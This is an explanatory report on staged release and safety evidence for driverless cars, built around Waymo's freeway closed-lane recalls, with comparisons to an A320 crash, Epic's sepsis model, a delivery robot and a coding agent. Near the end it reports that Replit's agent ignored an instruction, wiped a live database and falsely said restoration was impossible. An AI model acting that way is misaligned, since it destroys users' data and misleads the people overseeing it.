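Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, with invited riders and an employee monitoring the car from the front passenger seat. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides without that employee. That year it also expanded to San Antonio and, in Austin, launched the Cybercab, a two-seater designed without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after the launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The investigation opened too early to rest on much of a driving record, so it is weak evidence about how safe the car is.

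Tesla could move faster partly because its customers had done much of the work of test operators. They have driven billions of miles with its driver-assistance system, far more than any company could pay operators to drive, and over that distance even very rare events happen many times.

But customers are not trained observers. They take over when the software makes a mistake, but also when they are nervous, impatient or want a different route. When they prevent a crash, Tesla still has to work out what the car would have done. The crash record of supervised cars measures the driver and the software together, so it can't show what will happen when Tesla removes the driver. Waymo's driverless trips for staff test its software without a driver, though over far fewer miles.

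Local rules also differed. Texas required no driverless permit when Tesla launched in Austin. California did require one, and Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area kept an employee in the driver's seat in 2025.

### Why a pilot misses what a fleet meets every week

If an event happens on average once in m miles, the chance of meeting it at least once in n miles is

1 − e^(−n/m).

For an event that happens once in a million miles, this gives:

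| Driving | Miles | Chance of meeting the event |
|---|---|---|
| Short pilot | 100,000 | about 10% |
| Long staff trial | 1 million | 63% |
| Small public service | 3 million | 95% |
| Waymo's whole fleet in one week | about 4 million | 98% |

The event probably won't happen during the pilot, but the fleet will encounter it about four times a week. A company that expands straight from the pilot to the fleet should therefore expect new kinds of problems, even if the pilot went perfectly and the software hasn't changed.

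The formula assumes the events are spread out at random. But if workers close a freeway lane, every robotaxi on that route meets the same closure that night. Suppose errors still happen once per million miles on average, but in clusters of seven, one per car. The clusters are then seven million miles apart on average, and the pilot's chance of meeting one falls to 1.4%.

A pilot program's miles may also come from the wrong conditions. Road crews do much of their freeway work at night, so a million daytime miles might include hardly any closed lanes.

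Companies can partly avoid this problem by counting encounters instead of miles. Suppose Waymo wants 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed lanes. It would need about 3,000 encounters in a row without an entry, by the same calculation that gave 275 million miles for deaths. Road authorities announce many closures in advance, so Waymo could send cars to them with operators at the wheel. Ten cars that each passed ten closures a night would finish in a month. The closures would have to vary, though, because passing the same row of cones a hundred times shows little more than passing it once.

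### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo followed the stages in order for freeway driving. Its cars first drove on freeways with a safety driver, then with employees in Phoenix from 2024, and later with customers, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. When public freeway rides began in November 2025, Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) cited millions of freeway miles with employees and guests. At first, only some customers could take these rides.

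Waymo had also considered the hazards that later caused trouble. Pierre Kreitmann, a software engineering director at the company, told reporters that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, and that Waymo had studied these cases deeply and made sure its cars could handle them all. Koopman warned at the time that miles driven at low speeds don't necessarily predict what happens at high speeds.

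| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Public freeway rides begin in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area |
| 11 April 2026 | One car drives past a ramp-closure sign into a Phoenix work zone |
| 19 April | Five more do so |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
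| 29 July | Public riders return, starting in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight entries into closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall |

In Phoenix, the cars didn't recognise signs showing that ramps to planned roadworks were closed. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it identified and responded to closures. In the Bay Area a month later, cars already on the freeway drove between the cones into the adjacent closed lane. According to the June recall, the software failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

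CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes one such trip in May. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were going home to San Francisco when their car sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit. Slade thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential area.

According to the amended recall report to NHTSA, Waymo released new software that recognised freeway roadworks better, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside a work zone. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one. All the affected cars had the software by 29 June.

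Waymo also returned to freeways gradually. According to the report, this began on 25 June, but public riders had to wait until 29 July, when only Phoenix reopened. San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Miami were to follow, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. During the break, Waymo tested how its cars reacted to roadworks, partly in simulation.

### Eleven more entries

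NHTSA recall 26E086 addresses the autumn entries. It lists eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, as Rivers reports, with no collisions or injuries. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- or sixth-generation automated driving system.

On 6 November Waymo introduced an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had marked with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), which quotes the recall filing. The restrictions that followed the San Antonio flood also failed to keep cars away from a hazard.

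California's DMV based its ban partly on three cars that entered roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates their entry to 5 November. If that is right, these were not the same three cars as on 9 November and were probably among the earlier eight.

It is hard to tell whether the June software reduced the problem. Waymo's two recalls list 13 entries into closed lanes in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rates look similar, but the fleet had grown, so each car may have made fewer mistakes. To settle this, Waymo would need to publish how many closed lanes its cars encountered in each period, including those they handled correctly.

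The lack of listed entries between 25 June and 1 October was weak evidence that the fix had worked. The service had already gone longer without one under the old software, since the first listed entry came about five months after public freeway rides began.

### The highway patrol's traffic break

On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars slow or stop all traffic behind them, so that debris could be cleared from Interstate 280 in San Francisco. A driverless Waymo car tried to pass them. It briefly drove onto the shoulder, and several officers had to block it with their cars before it stayed behind them, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* and Rivers.

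Waymo hasn't explained why this happened. The software may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles, which it would normally be right to overtake on a freeway. The June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but according to the recall report, the improvement applies when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Clearing debris doesn't create a construction zone, so if the software worked as described, the improvement may not have applied on Interstate 280.

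Someone in another vehicle filmed the incident, and the video drew more than 3.3 million views. Without it, the public might never have heard of the incident, which the highway patrol said it had not been in touch with Waymo about. Crash data hadn't revealed the problem with roadworks either. Six Waymo cars had driven into closed work zones on Phoenix freeways in April, but when the company announced the June recall, NHTSA's data showed four incidents involving its cars on or near those freeways, none of them in a construction zone.

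### Did the stages work?

AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) reported that Waymo regarded the June recall as evidence of a working safety process, but argued that the company had repeatedly found blind spots only after incidents on the road. The autumn entries strengthened both arguments.

In Waymo's favour, a limited release is meant to find problems before they cause serious harm, and nobody reported an injury in the autumn entries. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the seven entries in May. In November it could stop all freeway driving and still provide more than half a million trips a week on other streets. Waymo told Engadget (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*) that the November recalls were "standard steps" as it expanded into more complex driving.

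The case against staged release is that more entries followed each fix. They came within a month of the April restrictions, about three months after freeway driving resumed in June, and three days after the November update. The later stages also used the public as test subjects, including road workers who had never agreed to take part. Waymo was also slower to act in the autumn, when it recorded eight entries without stopping its freeway service, and the nationwide pause came only after California's ban.

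Eleven entries without a collision are too few to show that the risk is low. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of causing a collision, all eleven would pass without one about 5% of the time (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05), so they can't rule out a risk nearly that high. The true risk may be much lower, particularly if the cars slowed down as the June software was meant to make them do.

The stages limited how far the cars could drive while they had a known problem, and Waymo could reverse the expansion quickly. The stages did much less to show that the cars were ready to return. Waymo would have had stronger evidence if it had first tested the new software in thousands of varied closures with operators on board. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo is now testing on freeways again with specialists behind the wheel. This puts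 its freeway programme back at the operator stage.

### Who approves each stage in the United States

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. A company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry robotaxi passengers. Cities have little say. Dave Cortese, a state senator who represents much of Santa Clara County, objects that local officials can't regulate the cars on their own streets.

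The DMV can also return a company to an earlier stage. Rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 allow it to restrict part of a driverless service, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). In 2023 the DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise then stopped testing nationwide. The 2026 order applies only to freeways, so it could protect road workers without ending the whole service. A regulator may be more willing to use a power that disrupts the company less.

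The freeway ban has no end date. Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other situations, and the DMV will then decide whether they may return. The agency noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action.

A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue notices of noncompliance for driverless cars. Legislators removed a provision that would have allowed ordinary tickets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025). In Arizona and Texas, officers can cite the car's registered owner.

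The federal government mostly acts after release. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects and require recalls. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that a manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety must report it, even if it has already fixed every car. Recalls put faults and remedies on the public record, but they don't necessarily keep cars off the road. For example, the school bus recall came after Waymo had updated its fleet.

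The June freeway recall shows how little the federal process controls a car's return to service, since NHTSA did not have to approve Waymo's software before the cars went back on freeways. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a report that Waymo had dated 12 June. In a version submitted on 17 June, Waymo described the remedy only in general terms and promised an update once the remedy was in use. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and the fuller description followed on 2 July.

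### Approval before release

Britain, the European Union and China give public authorities a larger role before release.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle as self-driving before anyone can use it as one. The law's safety principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's crash comparisons. An authorised company takes responsibility for how the car drives. The government planned to offer permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. Waymo has named London as one of its next cities.

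The EU uses type approval, in which an authority checks a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it. Its 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles requires the manufacturer to submit evidence about the design, its testing and the company's safety management. The authority can inspect this evidence and run its own tests. The EU initially limited approval to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Member states still decide where the vehicles may operate.

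Chinese cities have approved robotaxi services in small steps. Beijing, for example, let companies move the safety operator from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then to the back seat, and finally out of the car. The national government runs a separate approval programme for cars that people can buy. In December 2025 it approved the first two models that can drive themselves with a human ready to take over, each only on certain roads and below a set speed.

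Requiring a regulator's approval before release might not have caught Waymo's freeway problem. The regulator would have faced the same shortage of rare events as the company, and millions of freeway miles with employees would have looked reassuring. It might have asked how many closed lanes those miles included, which a company eager to launch has less reason to do. Approval would probably have made more difference in June, when a regulator could have kept the cars off freeways until it had examined the fix. It would also have delayed a service that, on city streets at least, has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and a long delay could itself lead to deaths.

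### What a safety case adds

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. An authority reviewing a car needs this argument as well as test results. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its principal author, requires a safety case for autonomous products such as driverless cars. The standard is voluntary in the United States unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding. The United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 also require a safety case.

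UL 4600 requires the company to write a safety case that defines "acceptably safe," explains why the car meets that definition, and gives the evidence. It doesn't require a specific number of test miles or set a maximum crash rate. The standard includes long lists of hazards and common mistakes to consider, and requires an independent assessment. It also covers the period after release, because changes to the roads or the software can make the safety case wrong.

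Here is how part of an invented safety case for closed freeway lanes might look.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car enters fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the closed lanes it meets |
| Argument | It avoids closures announced in advance, detects the cones and signs at others, and slows down and gets help if it enters one |
| Evidence | Results from varied closures on test tracks, in simulation and on roads with an operator |
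| Assumption | Road authorities announce at least 90% of closures, and the company receives the notices in time |
| Monitoring | The company counts closures met and lanes entered, and stops freeway driving after two entries in a month |

Writing the argument down this way helps expose gaps. An assessor might ask what happens when a worker moves a cone, or whether the same software fault could make the car miss both the signs and the cones. If it could, having two ways to detect a closure adds much less protection than it appears to.

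The limit on entries matters as much as the claim. UL 4600 calls such measures safety performance indicators, which are meant to show when part of the argument is no longer true. With a limit of two entries a month, Waymo would have stopped its freeway service well before the eleventh entry in autumn 2026. It would then have had to find out which part of its argument had failed. The fault might have been in the notices, the detection of cones or the car's choice between competing hazards, and each would have needed a different fix.

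A safety case can also give false confidence. The people who write it usually want the car to pass, so they may look harder for evidence that supports the claim than for evidence against it. If a hazard is missing from the list, it may be missing from the argument too, and an assessor with the same background as the designers may not notice. Monitoring helps because a car entering a closed lane is evidence against the claim, whether or not anyone predicted the reason. But monitoring works only if the company counts closed-lane entries even when nobody is hurt, and sets the limit on them before it has a busy service to protect.

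## Do other robots and AI systems fail in the same way?

Gaps in specifications have also contributed to failures in airliners, hospital software, delivery robots and coding agents. These systems differ from self-driving cars and from one another in how easily people can find such gaps before they cause harm.

### An airliner that landed on one leg

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, hit an embankment and caught fire. One of the two pilots and one of the 64 passengers died.

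An A320 has wheel brakes and two other means of slowing down after landing. Spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and reduce lift, so that more of the aircraft's weight presses on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Either could cause a crash if it opened fully in flight, so the aircraft's computers blocked both until certain conditions showed that it had landed. The official Polish report, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), gives the conditions:

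spoilers allowed = both main landing legs compressed, or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots

reversers allowed = both main landing legs compressed

A leg counted as compressed when it carried at least 6.3 tonnes.

These conditions suit an ordinary landing, but this time air traffic control had warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked right to counter a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, but the wings were still producing so much lift that the left leg didn't compress for another nine seconds. Water on the runway probably kept the wheels from spinning fast enough to meet the other condition for the spoilers. The pilots couldn't override the computers, and when the left leg compressed, only 1,275 metres of runway remained.

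The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what the delay cost. Over those 1,275 metres the aircraft slowed from 79 to 37 metres per second, an average deceleration of 1.92 m/s². At the first touch it was moving at 87.5 metres per second. Slowing at the same rate from there, it would have needed

87.5² ÷ (2 × 1.92) ≈ 1,990 metres

to stop, and it had 2,030. An immediate response might therefore have kept the aircraft on the runway, but only just, and tyres grip a wet runway less well at higher speeds.

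The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause and the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, over the aircraft's limit of 10. A cockpit display showed the wind, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. The airline's manual didn't explain how to calculate the extra runway they would need at the higher speed.

The commission asked Airbus to consider an emergency override, but regulators later required a different change. In August 1996, DGAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996), an order from the French aviation authority, gave airlines 12 months to activate a new spoiler function. The American regulator followed with FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A320 and A321 Series Airplanes* (1998), which explains that the function partly raises the spoilers when only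 one main landing gear leg is compressed, and puts the cost at $1,020 per aircraft. Neither order mentions Warsaw, but both describe the same danger, a delay in slowing down after landing in a strong crosswind or on a contaminated runway.

Partial spoilers are a sensible compromise, since they would presumably do less harm than full ones if the computers wrongly detected a landing. In Warsaw they would have helped only while the right leg stayed compressed, and it bounced, according to the report.

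### A sepsis model that did worse in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic medical records, released a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis and alerted staff when it was high. Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

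Researchers usually evaluate such models by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, based on data from three sites. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, which they called substantially worse than Epic's figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined three outside studies covering more than 900,000 cases and reported an AUC of 0.65.

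An earlier study of admitted patients, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at its standard settings and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the Michigan hospital stays. At these rates, the model would catch 23 cases in 1,000 stays, miss 47 and raise about 170 false alarms.

Part of the problem was how Epic had defined sepsis when it trained the model. One of the Michigan researchers said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had used billing codes. He didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered that definition imprecise and of little clinical use. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so this input could improve the model's score without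 making it useful as a warning.

Epic's sepsis model also did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to a nine-hospital study described in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other illnesses in sicker patients. If so, collecting more data from hospitals with healthier patients wouldn't help much.

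Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, addresses the earlier criticisms of the method, and lets each hospital adjust the model using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems.

| | Epic's own AUC | AUC at the four health systems |
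|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Second version | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

The second version did better at every site, and this time the results were consistent with Epic's figures. However, all four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the results don't show how well it works without that adjustment. The sites also needed very different alert thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set its threshold at a risk score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer cases.

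False alarms remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours. The model also can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases.

### A delivery robot that crossed on red

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, on a red light. A bus driver braked sharply but still hit it. Standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were hurt, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*.

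Estonian rules require a delivery robot to give way and to make sure a road is safe before it crosses. Starship Technologies, which developed the robot, said the robot had misread the signals. In El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, gives several possible reasons: it was dark, a lit billboard was behind the traffic lights, the pedestrian and vehicle lights lined up from where the robot stood, and the robot's light sensor hadn't worked properly.

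The sensor fault sounds like a malfunction, while the billboard and the lined-up signals look more like an omission, since both are common in cities but the robot's training or tests may not have included them together. Aaviksoo added that the robot may have decided to cross partly because no vehicles were approaching. If the software treated a quiet road as evidence of a green light, its checks of the signal and the traffic could both fail for the same reason.

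The injured people were inside the bus and never touched the robot. If the driver had stopped in time, a score based only on the robot's own collisions would not have included their injuries.

The bus company said that the robot had fled, but Aaviksoo disputes this in ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*. He says the robot contacted Starship's office, whose staff moved it to the kerb, where it waited for about ten minutes. The staff saw that the bus had left and that no police or ambulance had come, so they concluded that the matter was settled. The bus driver had asked whether anyone needed an ambulance, and nobody had said yes.

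Starship plans to make its robots safer mainly through software changes. It also routed them away from the junction while it investigated, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. The rerouting protects people only at that crossing, and other crossings also have billboards.

Wilkins (2026) reports in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* that Starship also faces a lawsuit in Arizona, in which a 73-year-old woman alleges that one of its robots knocked her down and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. If she is right, the robot, like the Cruise car in San Francisco, lacked a safe response to a person on the ground in front of it.

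### A coding agent that deleted a live database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which writes programs and runs commands on its own. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission. According to his public posts, it then ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

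Lemkin's instruction covered this case and the agent broke it, so the failure did not come from taking an incomplete instruction too literally. The gap was in the agent's permissions. Only an instruction in the chat told it not to change the live database, and nothing in the software enforced that limit. The agent later wrote that it had panicked, but a model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted.

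Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was automatically separating customers' development databases from their live ones, and working on a mode in which the agent can discuss a plan without touching the code. Separate databases are the stronger safeguard because they work even when the agent ignores the user's instructions.

### Limits, reports and stages

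| | Enforcing operating limits | Reporting failures | Releasing in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Easy for areas, hard for fog or roadworks | Crash reports and recalls, but many harmless mistakes stay hidden | By area, speed and weather |
| Airliners | Computers enforce some limits and pilots the rest | Public investigations of serious accidents | Test flights before passengers |
| Hospital models | Easy for missing data, hard for unusual patients | Mostly outside research | Silent trials before alerts |
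| Delivery robots | Easy for areas, hard for confusing signals | Patchy | Local pilot schemes |
| Coding agents | Easy if software controls access | Often the user or developer's choice | Trials on copies of the data |

A limit is easiest to enforce when a machine can check it exactly. A database can refuse every command from an agent that lacks permission, but a car has to estimate whether fog is too thick. Starship can easily keep its robots away from one junction, but it would need a list of all junctions with confusing lights, or software that recognises them, to keep its robots away from every one.

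Strict enforcement can also do harm if the limit is wrong. The A320's computers enforced landing conditions that the pilots couldn't override. Following the tailwind limit would have prevented the accident, but that was left to the pilots. Designers therefore have to decide which limits a person may override. For the A320, letting the spoilers rise partway was safer than giving the pilots full control or no control of them.

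Whether a failure gets reported depends a lot on how obvious it is. An airliner running off a runway is hard to miss, but a patient whose sepsis the model missed looks like any other very sick patient. Researchers discovered that problem only by comparing the model's scores with outcomes across thousands of hospital stays. Corrections also spread unevenly. Aviation authorities ordered airlines to make the spoiler change, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's first model in August 2025 (Wong et al., 2026), three years after Epic had released the second.

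Delivery robots fall somewhere in between. In Estonia, a robot's operator must alert the emergency services if it can tell, for example through a camera, that someone has been hurt. This rule doesn't help much when the injured people are inside a bus, where the operator may not be able to see them. Estonia's transport authority told ERR News that its accident records contained no casualties involving delivery robots, but warned that some accidents may have gone unreported. According to Tu in *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?*, American cities are still working out what data to require, although robot companies have been more willing to share data than driverless car companies.

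Hospitals can stage a model's release in a way that carmakers can't, by first running it without showing staff its scores and seeing which patients develop sepsis. Unlike an operator who takes over from a car, a hidden score doesn't change what happens next, so the hospital can compare the prediction with the real outcome. Even so, Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

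Test flights, like test drives, can't cover every combination of conditions. The aircraft that crashed in Warsaw had completed 6,721 flights before a fast approach, a crosswind, a tailwind and a wet runway coincided.

Chicago's delivery robot pilot will end in May 2027 unless the city council acts, The Spokesman-Review reports. Mayor Brandon Johnson says the pilot is meant to evaluate the robots and find what needs improving, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. The council has to decide by then, and to decide well it will need to know how far the robots travelled and how often they hit or obstructed people.

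Coding agents are the easiest of these systems to release in stages. A company can let an agent work on a copy of its database, where a deletion does almost no harm, and keep backups of the real one. The copy has to resemble the live system closely enough to reveal mistakes, and the agent must not have access to both.
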